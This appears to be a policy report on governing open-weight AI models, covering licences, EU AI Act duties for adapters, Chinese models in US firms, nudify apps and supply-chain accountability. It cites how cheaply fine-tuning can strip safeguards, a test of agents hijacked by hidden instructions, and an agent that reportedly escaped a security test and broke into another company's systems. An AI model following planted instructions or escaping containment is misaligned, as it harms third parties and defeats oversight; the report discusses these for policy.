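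Many licences contain no limits on use. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that mainly requires users to give credit and note their changes. Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, keep much of the open-source form but add limits on use, usually about 13 in an annex, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* notes that only 0.54% of the model repositories on Hugging Face used OpenRAIL, the best-known family of these licences, in September 2022. Restrictions have since become more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with unrestricted licences were losing share of downloads, mostly to models with acceptable-use policies.

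Some licence conditions protect the developer's business and do nothing for safety. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, mentions limits on commercial use and bans on using a model's outputs to train a competitor. A regulator should therefore check what licences restrict before relying on them.

### Who can enforce a licence

Usually only the copyright holder or its agent can sue over a broken licence. So a woman whose face appears in a fake nude picture generally can't sue the person who modified the model for breaking the developer's terms, and the developer may have little to gain from suing. A hosting platform can remove a modified model that breaks the original model's licence, as Hugging Face did with one that imitated the Chinese president's voice, but people can still use existing copies.

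The legal basis for use-restricting licences is also uncertain. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that they are a type of copyright licence, and that nobody knows whether copyright protects machine-learning models. Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on a contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it.

According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers of the Swiss model family Apertus publish the weights under Apache 2.0, but people who download them from Hugging Face must first agree to an acceptable-use policy. The developers may have a contract with each person who agrees, but Apache 2.0 lets that person give the model to someone else, who never sees the policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that Apache's broad permissions leave no room for such limits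 on use and often override them.

It can also be hard to tell which models a licence covers. Programmers have fairly settled ideas about what counts as a modified version of software, but there are many more ways to derive one model from another. For example, someone can train a small model on a large model's answers without copying any weights.

The best-known test of a licence involved Meta's Llama. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people in China used the model for military purposes, which its licence explicitly prohibited. They treat the reports as allegations, and their brief account doesn't show how useful the model was. The licence gave Meta grounds to object, but Meta could not switch off the copies, and a court order from another country would be unlikely to stop a military from using them.

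Licences have more influence over ordinary businesses than over people who modify a model anonymously. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* predicts that companies will comply because breaking the terms would expose them to legal risk. A hospital software firm with lawyers and assets will probably obey a ban on diagnosing patients without a doctor. Someone who anonymously modifies a model to make abusive images probably won't obey a ban on doing so, so a licence is a poor substitute for a law against making them.

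### Why open-source advocates object

Open-source software by definition allows any use, so a model with a list of forbidden uses isn't open source, however sensible the list. This is partly a dispute about a name, but the restrictions also cause practical problems. If every developer writes its own list, someone who merges three models has to obey all three lists, which may conflict. A vague ban on "harmful" uses can also discourage legitimate ones, such as testing a model for weaknesses, and let a private company decide what counts as harm.

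CEPA explains that developers adopted these licence restrictions because people can misuse open-weight models on a large scale. That is a good reason to want limits, but most of the worst uses are already crimes. Where the law is clear, a licence adds little, except that the developer may also be able to sue. Licences are more helpful for limiting uses that are lawful but risky, provided developers agree on standard wording.

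### How quickly restrictions disappear

A restriction can affect later users only if they can find out about it. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this information survives as people modify models. In October 2025, the researchers collected data on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face, excluding those with restricted access.

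The researchers reconstructed the models' family tree by looking for each model's parents in its tags, description and name. For example, a name ending in "GGUF" usually means the model is a compressed copy of another. This gave them 1,033,781 links between models and their parents. When GPT-5 independently looked for the parents of 417 sampled models, agreement between the two methods was about 94%.

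A second program searched each licence for restrictions on harmful use. It looked for phrases such as "must not" near words such as "surveillance" or "malware", and for mentions of licences known to restrict use. Its results matched a person's labels for 95% of a test set of 200 licence texts.

Xu and colleagues then took the 1,916 models that had no known parent and carried such a restriction, and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. A step is one modification, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps:

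share still showing a restriction ≈ 0.5^(number of steps ÷ 1.31)

By this formula, about 59% of models still show a restriction after one step, 20% after three and 7% after five. The pattern was broadly similar for descendants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Adapters may remove restrictions unintentionally. They often leave the licence field blank, so nobody can tell from public information which rules apply. Other models have a licence but an ancestor without one, or parents with conflicting terms. Xu and colleagues call a model auditable if public evidence can settle which restrictions apply or show that its licence contradicts its parent's. They define the "governance horizon" as the first step in a model's lineage at which no more than 20% of models are auditable. They found it at the seventh step, where the share fell to 9%.

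This makes the problem sound more distant than it is. Only 38% of models were auditable after a single step, though the share rose above half at times between steps two and four before falling sharply. With a cut-off of 40% instead of 20%, the horizon would have been one step. The early losses also affect far more users, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that only 7% of downloads went to models that people had modified in two or more rounds.

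Merging models can also remove licence restrictions on harmful use. When all of a merged model's parents with readable licences restricted harmful use, 4.5% of the merged models had a permissive licence such as Apache. The share was 6.6% when only some of those parents restricted it. The difference is small, and Xu and colleagues could not fully rule out that the models' ages explain it.

They compared these results with PyPI, a library of Python software packages. They started with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people to share modified versions on the same terms, and scored the licences of packages that depend on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. Python packages list the packages they depend on in a machine-readable form, whereas a fine-tuned model's weights contain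 no record of where they came from. The comparison is rough, because one study measured how strict licences were and the other whether restrictions were visible, but it suggests that openness alone doesn't make the information disappear.

### What platforms could require

Xu and colleagues also simulated three rules that a hosting platform could apply to models with missing licence information. One would give a model the strictest terms among its ancestors, and another would pass on terms only if its ancestors' terms matched. With half the gaps filled, neither of these rules moved the horizon beyond seven steps, because many models have no ancestor with a readable licence.

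Under the third rule, every model would need a declared licence, and the platform would treat a model as restricted if it had nothing to inherit. This raised the average horizon to 8.5 steps with half the gaps filled and 19.8 with three-quarters filled, although the second estimate ranged from 8 to more than 30. The improvement depends partly on assuming that the original developers wanted restrictions. Some may have wanted none, in which case the platform would be inventing a rule on their behalf.

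The platform could help more simply by refusing to publish a derivative model until the uploader names its parents and picks a licence, and by automatically copying the parents' restrictions onto the new page. Uploaders could lie, but most of the missing information is probably due to carelessness. Xu and colleagues also propose registries of derivative models and digital signatures that stay with the weights, but these methods are at an early stage.

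The study covers one platform at one moment and doesn't measure whether people obeyed the restrictions they could see. A missing notice doesn't cancel a legal duty, so someone who adapts a model may have to obey terms they have no practical way of discovering. This is a good reason for regulators not to rely on licences alone.

### The developer's duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. The *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the European Commission, the EU's executive, applies these terms. As a rough guide, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can produce language, or make images or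 video from text. If a company develops such a model and uploads it to a hosting platform, the company is the provider, not the platform.

A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. The table shows who has to do what, according to a Commission Q&A.

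| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model released as open source | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
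| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people obtain, use, modify and share the model without payment. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies to get another licence once they have a certain number of users. But the European Commission (2025) accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten safety, security or fundamental rights. Some RAILs could therefore count as open source under the Act even though they don't meet the usual definition.

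The exemption is based on the idea that an open release already makes a model transparent, which is only partly true because the weights alone reveal little about how the developer trained the model. The Commission recognises this gap for training data, which is why open-source developers still have to summarise that data. It would be reasonable to also ask them for a short safety note for people who adapt the model.

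A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming a model's provider by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. The developer can therefore use a single sentence in a licence to pass its legal duties to a company that knows much less about the model.

### When an adapter becomes a provider

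The AI Act says that people can modify a model into a new one but doesn't say when this makes them providers. In the Commission's view, it happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest measuring this by the computing power the adapter used:

the adapter probably becomes a provider if modification compute > original training compute ÷ 3

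If an adapter can't find out or estimate how much computing went into the original model, it uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

An adapter that becomes a provider needs to document only the modification, and to cover only the new data in its copyright policy and training summary. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The adapter must then notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for models with systemic risk.

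Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold is one third of that, or 10^24. One adapter fine-tunes the model for customer service, and another continues its general training on a large new dataset.

| | Fine-tuning | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used | 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Share of the original training | About 0.003% | 50% |
| Compared with the threshold | 10,000 times below | 1.5 times above |
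| Probably a provider? | No | Yes |

Even if the second adapter's operations are added to the developer's, the total is 4.5 × 10^24, below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The second adapter would therefore have the ordinary duties, or only the copyright and training-summary duties if it released the model as open source.

The fixed figures can change who counts as a provider. If the developer had kept its training compute secret and the adapters could not estimate it, the threshold would fall from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 operations. An adapter that used 10^23 operations would then become a provider and take on the extra work that involves, though it would have been well below the threshold if the developer had disclosed its compute. Requiring developers to publish training compute would be an easy way to prevent this.

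### A cheap change can remove the safeguards

The one-third test is a poor measure of danger, because undoing a safeguard takes far less computing than training a model. At 10^15 operations a second, one data-centre chip could perform 10^20 operations in about 28 hours, which would cost about $110 at $4 an hour. Training is slower in practice, but even at a third of that speed the same work would cost about $330.

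This much compute would be enough for a serious attack. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens in the attack they tried on their filtered models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. One pass through those tokens would therefore take about 1.3 × 10^20 operations for a model with 69 billion weights, ten times as many as theirs. The threshold in the example is almost 8,000 times higher, and many safeguards fail after much less training. Merging two models involves hardly any training, so the test may not detect it at all.

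Whoever adapts the model for customer service might also weaken its safeguards by accident, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which standard tests often missed such damage. The adapter would have no duty as a provider to check for it, and the original developer may never learn that the modified model exists.

The Act's wording leaves some room for a stricter reading. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model with systemic risk arguably changes that risk significantly, however little computing power they use. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative" and require a case-by-case assessment. They also aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission's questions and answers say that adapters become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third figure, so an adapter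 who stays under it has good reason to expect no duties.

### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

The Commission wants people to be able to build on existing models without the paperwork that a new one requires. It expects a modification above the threshold to use a lot of new data and to change the model in ways that the original developer could not have foreseen. It set the threshold as a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same change takes more computing on a larger model. People who adapt large models would reach a fixed threshold more easily than those who adapt small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and says it may revise it as people use more computing to adapt models.

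The practical case for this is strong, since most derivative models are probably harmless. If everyone who adapted a model had to send documents to the authorities, volunteers might stop publishing and officials would have little time for the dangerous cases.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticizes the Act more broadly for assuming that models' risks stay fairly stable and that each actor has a clearly separate role. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, and does not specifically criticize the one-third test. But neither assumption is safe for an open-weight model that several adapters have changed. Each adapter can stay below the threshold, so the last version may behave very differently from the first without anyone becoming responsible for the difference.

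The Commission's reasoning justifies exempting most adapters from the full set of duties, but not from every duty. The law could reasonably require anyone who distributes a modified model commercially to name the original, describe the change and repeat a few basic safety tests. Someone who deliberately removes safeguards from a model with systemic risk should have to meet the stricter duties, however little computing the removal took. These requirements would still miss many volunteers, because the Act's market rules apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. An unpaid hobbyist may therefore have no duties as a provider, even for a modification above the threshold.

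### A ban based on what a system does

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that in July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans don't depend on how much computing anyone used, and they have no open-source exemption.

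Someone who puts an AI system on the market breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such images. Supplying a general system can also break it, but only if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces these images without significant technical modification and lacks adequate safeguards. This sensibly makes developers responsible for preventing abuse that takes little effort, and makes anyone who retrains an image model specifically to undress people responsible for that purpose, however little retraining it took.

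The bans apply to AI systems. An app that digitally undresses people is clearly a system, but a small add-on file for an image model might not be one until somebody combines it with the software needed to run it. A court may have to decide whether the bans cover the person who uploaded the file.

### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

The same amending law postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* mentions no change to the rules on adapters or to the open-source exemption for general-purpose models in its summary of the law's main changes.

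The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

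Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The office also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems, which could help an adapter whose questions to a developer go unanswered.

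The Commission's public warnings have concerned the original developers. In September a spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). There is no sign so far of a case against anyone who adapted a model. A recall would achieve much less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, since existing copies would keep working.

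### The American approach

US federal policy has not used a threshold like the EU's to decide when an adapter takes on a developer's duties. NIST's draft guideline on misuse is voluntary, but it covers adapters no matter how little computing power they use, so it applies to the $110 fine-tune that the EU's test misses.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule exempted models whose weights were public. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the Commerce Department made this exemption because it thought the economic and social benefits of published weights outweighed the risks at that time. By the same reasoning, someone who modified a model could have avoided the rule by publishing the new weights, however dangerous the changes.

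## Setting duties for application developers and distribution platforms

A company can build a product on an open-weight model without training or modifying the model itself. It still writes the model's standing instructions, decides which documents and tools the model can use, and deals with the customers. For example, a firm that builds a homework helper for 12-year-olds knows how old its users are, can see what they ask, and hears from parents when an answer upsets a child, while the model's original developer has none of this information.

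But the firm may know less about the model than anyone before it in the supply chain, especially if several people have modified it.

### What an application developer needs from others

The firm has to choose a model, find out where it came from, test it with the kinds of questions children will ask, add filters, watch how people use the product, and update it. For each task, it needs something from actors earlier in the supply chain.

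| Task | What the application developer needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a base model | Intended uses, known weaknesses, licence terms and safety test results | Model developer, evaluation providers |
| Check its origin | The names of its parent models and a list of changes | Model adapters, hosting platform |
| Test it in the intended setting | Known failures, and the safeguards that modification may have weakened | Model developer, model adapters |
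| Add filters | Filtering software, with an account of what it misses | Model developer or a specialist supplier |
| Monitor use | Usage records, if another company runs the model, and somewhere to report faults | Inference host, model developer |
| Update | Warnings about faults, and corrected versions | Model developer, model adapters, hosting platform |

A firm that downloads a free model usually can't demand any of this, but it can refuse to use a poorly documented model. If it uses one anyway, it should run the missing tests itself. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* recommends recording each model's source, version, licence, file hashes, hosting location and owner. With those records, a firm can tell within minutes whether a warning about a model affects its products.

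### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their staff had collected documents and briefings over seven months from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace.

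Most of the evidence about what the companies do comes from the companies themselves, so it is fairly strong. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American businesses use these models.

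Anysphere built Cursor's Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, Cursor's customers couldn't check the base model's record because they didn't know which model it was.

The evidence of dependence is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If a developer changes its terms, a company can keep using a copy it has already downloaded, but it could lose access to newer versions.

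Some of the dangers in the report would remain even if Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor all switched to American models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a finding that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. That is a good reason to worry about attackers, but they can download the model whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen. Independent researchers also found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, which is more directly relevant to a coding tool like Cursor. A company can test for this when choosing a model.

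*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairmen's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They asked the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computers and to buy their products, according to a statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

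The Composer 2 case directly supports the bill of materials. The bans need more justification, because they use a model's country of origin as a measure of its risk. They would also be hard to enforce without a bill of materials, since a supplier may not know that a model it uses is derived from a Chinese one.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already said that lawmakers who feared for users' data were "misunderstanding" the technology. In *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*, Lung quotes him as saying that Chinese companies "don't have access to any data". The committees largely accepted this point, agreeing that running the models in the US substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China. But running them there doesn't address the worry about insecure code, because a model can write insecure code on any server.

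Airbnb later said that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which also uses Qwen, said it had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. Retraining may well correct political bias, but a customer would need test results to confirm that it had.

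Before the report came out, a July article for the Atlantic Council opposed broader restrictions, arguing that the law should target conduct, such as stealing trade secrets, instead of banning code. The writer asked how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved. The writer is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but the question is fair and any ban would have to answer it. The article accepted that the government may decline to buy particular AI products, so it conflicts less with the proposed limits on federal work than with a general ban.

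The Trump administration is considering a milder measure that would require companies that use Chinese models to disclose this on their websites. AsiaOne describes the aim as discouraging use of the models through a "name and shame" campaign. Customers would learn very little from a notice that gives only the model's country. A more useful rule would require every company selling an AI product to tell business customers the base model's name and version, who modified it, and how the company tested the result.

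### Testing and running the application

A model that is safe in one product may be dangerous in another. TechRepublic cites a NIST evaluation of how well AI agents resist hijacking, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Agents using the most secure DeepSeek model tested were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using American models. This matters much more for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can issue refunds than for a model that only summarises a company's own reports. The result also applies only to the versions NIST tested. An application developer should therefore test the exact model it plans to use, with the product's real instructions and tools.

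For the homework helper, the firm could ask teachers and child-safety specialists to write test questions. Some should be about schoolwork and others about subjects children may raise anyway, such as bullying or self-harm. The firm should decide before testing which answers would stop the launch.

Limiting what a product can do is often easier than filtering all its output. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), from the Center for American Progress, suggests replacing open text boxes with menus where possible and restricting the information a model can draw on. An image app could have users choose a subject and a style from lists, so they couldn't request a nude picture of a classmate. The homework helper has to accept typed questions, but it could answer only from approved textbooks and direct a distressed child to a person who can help.

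The Center also wants safety filters on by default. A company that sells access to its own closed model can require them, but an open-weight developer can only supply and recommend them. A regulator that wants every children's product to use filters must therefore place the duty on the application developer.

Users' complaints need to reach companies further up the supply chain. In 2024 the Center found that users of Snapchat's chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, could report problems through the app only to Snapchat. With an open-weight model, the application developer may be the only company that receives complaints. The developer should remove personal details and pass on reports of any fault that seems to come from the model, since other products that use the model may have the same fault.

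The firm also has to decide when to update, since installing each new version immediately could introduce new faults and never updating would leave old ones in place. It can repeat its tests on every new version and keep the previous one in case the update goes wrong. It should also be able to switch off the chatbot without shutting down the whole product.

### Nudify apps in app stores

These duties depend on the developer wanting a safe product. The makers of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, usually want the opposite, so distribution platforms have to act instead. Apple and Google both prohibit such apps, but in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, counted 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026).

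Apple then removed 24 apps, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*, or 28, according to AppleWorld.Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). Google said it had suspended several apps but at first gave no number. The researchers later reported in Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* that each company had removed more than two dozen.

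The researchers looked again in April, and Campaign for Accountability said that search suggestions and advertisements in both stores sometimes led users straight to nudify apps. For example, IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that typing "AI NS" into Apple's store brought up the suggestion "image to video ai nsfw". Thirty-one of the apps the researchers identified had age ratings that made them available to minors. After hearing from the researchers and Bloomberg, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

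Both companies could evidently remove these apps once someone pointed them out, but outsiders found apps that the companies' reviews had missed. Google also said that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the age ratings in its store. That may explain a wrong rating, but Google still decides whether to list the app.

App stores could do much of the researchers' work themselves. A reviewer can give an image-editing app a computer-generated picture of an adult who doesn't exist and ask it to remove the clothes. The store should repeat the test from time to time, because many apps run their models on remote servers, where the developer can switch models without submitting an update. When an app fails, the store should check the same developer's other apps and warn rival stores. It should also stop suggesting searches for such apps and refuse to advertise them. The store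 can do all of this without knowing which model an app uses.

Social networks carry advertisements for these apps too. In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI nudify apps to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its advertising checks. A network can make evasion harder by verifying advertisers' identities and testing the advertised app, since the advertisement may look innocent.

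### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to threaten to do so, whether the images are real or made with AI. The criminal provisions took effect immediately. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to give victims a way to request removal.

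The duty covers websites and apps that mainly carry material from their users, but not email. The person in the picture, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and says that person did not consent to its publication. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can take action against platforms that don't comply.

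The Act covers published images. It doesn't require an app store to remove the app that made them, or punish someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it private. The duty to look for identical copies may also not cover slightly altered ones, so a victim might have to complain again. The EU's new bans apply earlier, to AI systems that produce such images.

False complaints are another problem, because the Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith and gives the person who posted it no right of appeal. A cautious platform will therefore delete anything doubtful, which could include news photographs. An appeals process like the one suggested earlier for hosting platforms would reduce this risk.

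### Labels for AI-generated content

A label can tell viewers that a picture came from AI, or help investigators trace it. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish labels that people can see or hear from hidden ones, such as watermarks, which software detects. They ask model developers to build in hidden labels, and application developers to keep these and add visible ones. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems for generating content, including open-source ones, to mark the output in a machine-readable form.

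Hidden labels work better for images, sound and video than for text. In 2024 Srikumar and colleagues judged that it was not yet technically feasible to embed a watermark in a language model's weights. Instead, the software that runs the model has to add the watermark as it produces each answer. An inference host can do this for all its customers, but someone running an open-weight model privately can skip this step.

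A missing label doesn't show that a picture is real. The people most likely to remove labels are those who want to deceive others, so a platform that treated unlabelled pictures as authentic would help them. Even a correct label does little for the victim of a fake nude, who may suffer just as much when everyone knows the picture is fake.

Platforms can still get some value from labels. They can keep hidden labels intact when they compress or resize uploads, show viewers what those labels contain, and automatically label anything made with their own AI tools. They can also ask uploaders to declare realistic AI content and penalise those who lie. Detection software makes mistakes, so a platform should use its results to choose posts for human review rather than as proof that someone has lied. Rules against fraud and sexual abuse should apply whether or not a post has a label.

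### Acting before a victim complains

A serious objection to relying on application developers and platforms is that they may act only after someone has suffered harm. If a teenager's classmates have seen a fake nude picture of her, removing it within 48 hours helps, but she has already been humiliated. She also has to find and report the picture, possibly on every site where it appears.

This objection is strong against any scheme that relies mainly on complaints, but many late-stage controls work without them. An app developer can block requests to undress the person in a photograph, an app store can reject a nudify app before anyone downloads it, and a social network can reject advertisements for such apps. A network can also check uploads against hashes of images that victims have already reported, which can spare victims from reporting every copy.

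Preventive measures also affect legitimate users. A filter that blocks all nudity will stop some artists and medical educators from using an app, and software that scans uploads will sometimes flag innocent family photographs. It makes sense to accept more of these mistakes in an app that edits photographs of strangers than in one for medical illustration, and to let people appeal.

None of these controls applies to someone who runs a modified image model at home, so the duties of application developers and platforms should add to those of actors earlier in the supply chain, not replace them. When a platform receives a complaint, it should ask the victim whether it may share the details with the app store and any other company that could prevent more such pictures.

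## Tracing a harm and deciding who answers for it

Taking down a harmful app or picture protects future victims, but it doesn't compensate the person already hurt. Compensation requires working out which model caused the harm, who shaped its behaviour and which of those actors should pay. With an open-weight model, each actor may sincerely believe that someone else should pay.

### Why responsibility goes missing

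In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the "problem of many hands" to computing. When many people contribute to a harmful result, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, even if several made mistakes. She pointed out that computer systems are usually the work of organisations and often include components from elsewhere. Software sellers also insisted on owning their programs but denied liability for what the programs did, which she called a "vacuum" of accountability.

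*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that AI has made it harder to trace a harm and decide who answers for it. In the past, one company generally assembled the parts and sold the finished program. Now several companies may each run their own part of a product and pass data to one another, with nobody in control of the whole.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what an actor can find out about its supply chain. A company generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further away, but not the rest. Cobbe and colleagues write mainly about AI that large cloud companies run as a service, where the provider has an account and a contract for each customer. But an open-weight developer may not know even the first person who adapts its model.

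Several organisations can also shape a single answer. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model, but can't see the prompts that others have added. A company could therefore search its own prompt for the cause of a fault that came from another organisation's prompt. It is hard to know how often this happens. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively little about the relationships between organisations in these chains.

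Some engineers don't think it is their job to look any further. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, including four university researchers, seven contributors to open-source projects and employees of eight companies.

The participants acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it. Programmers divide software into modules so that each person can work on one without understanding the others, and the participants tended to divide responsibility the same way. One compared their work to making equipment that produces pipe, which a customer might turn into gun barrels. An engineer who had built a translation demo from open-source components expected the client who deployed the final service to handle any bias.

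A sample of 27 people, all but one of them men, can't show how common this attitude is. The interviews also recorded how people described their work, which may differ from what they do. But the findings help explain why a general instruction to "consider downstream harms" may achieve little. Widder and Nafus criticise ethics checklists for assuming that an engineer can see and control the whole system. They prefer to build on the working relationships engineers already have. For example, an adapter could promise to report any serious fault in its model to the companies it knows are using it.

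### Reconstructing what happened

Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot like the one described earlier, which a software company built on a medical version of a large developer's open-weight model. This time, an anonymous adapter made the medical version and uploaded it to a hosting platform. A patient follows the chatbot's advice, takes ten times the right dose of a medicine and ends up in hospital.

The software company should first identify which version of the model answered the patient and whose computers ran it. The model's name isn't enough, because the uploader may have replaced the files since. A file hash shows which files the company was using. The company can then check the model's hosting page to see which models it was adapted from, if whoever adapted it listed them.

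Before anyone repairs the chatbot, the company should save the conversation, the model files, the settings, the filters and any documents the model consulted. Every organisation that added a system prompt has to save its own, since the others can't see it. If the hosting platform removes the model, it should keep a sealed copy for investigators.

Good records can show investigators much of what an AI system did. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an AI agent that escaped from a security test and broke into another company's systems, in an attack that lasted four and a half days. Investigators recovered records of roughly 17,600 of its actions. But if the patient had run the medical model on a home computer, that computer might hold the only record of what happened.

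Investigators can use the saved files to test where the dangerous advice came from. They might ask the original model, the medical version and the complete chatbot the same 100 questions about doses. Suppose the original gives three dangerous answers, the medical version 30 and the chatbot 24. The increase from three to 30 is strong evidence that the adapter introduced most of the problem. The drop from 30 to 24 is weak evidence that the chatbot's filters helped, because it could easily be chance.

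This test shows what caused the bad advice, but not who was at fault. The developer may share the blame if it knew that fine-tuning made its model's advice about doses unreliable but didn't warn anyone.

### Warning others without a recall

Other patients need protection before this investigation is finished. That same day, the software company can stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses, and it should warn every clinic that uses it. The company should also contact the inference host, the hosting platform, the original developer and, through the model's page, the adapter.

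Warnings easily get lost when each actor relies on the next to pass them on. If warnings pass through three actors and each forwards 80% of those it gets, only 51% will reach the end. The software company should therefore also report to a public body that can warn everyone at once. If the notice includes the model's file hash, other companies can quickly check whether they use the same version.

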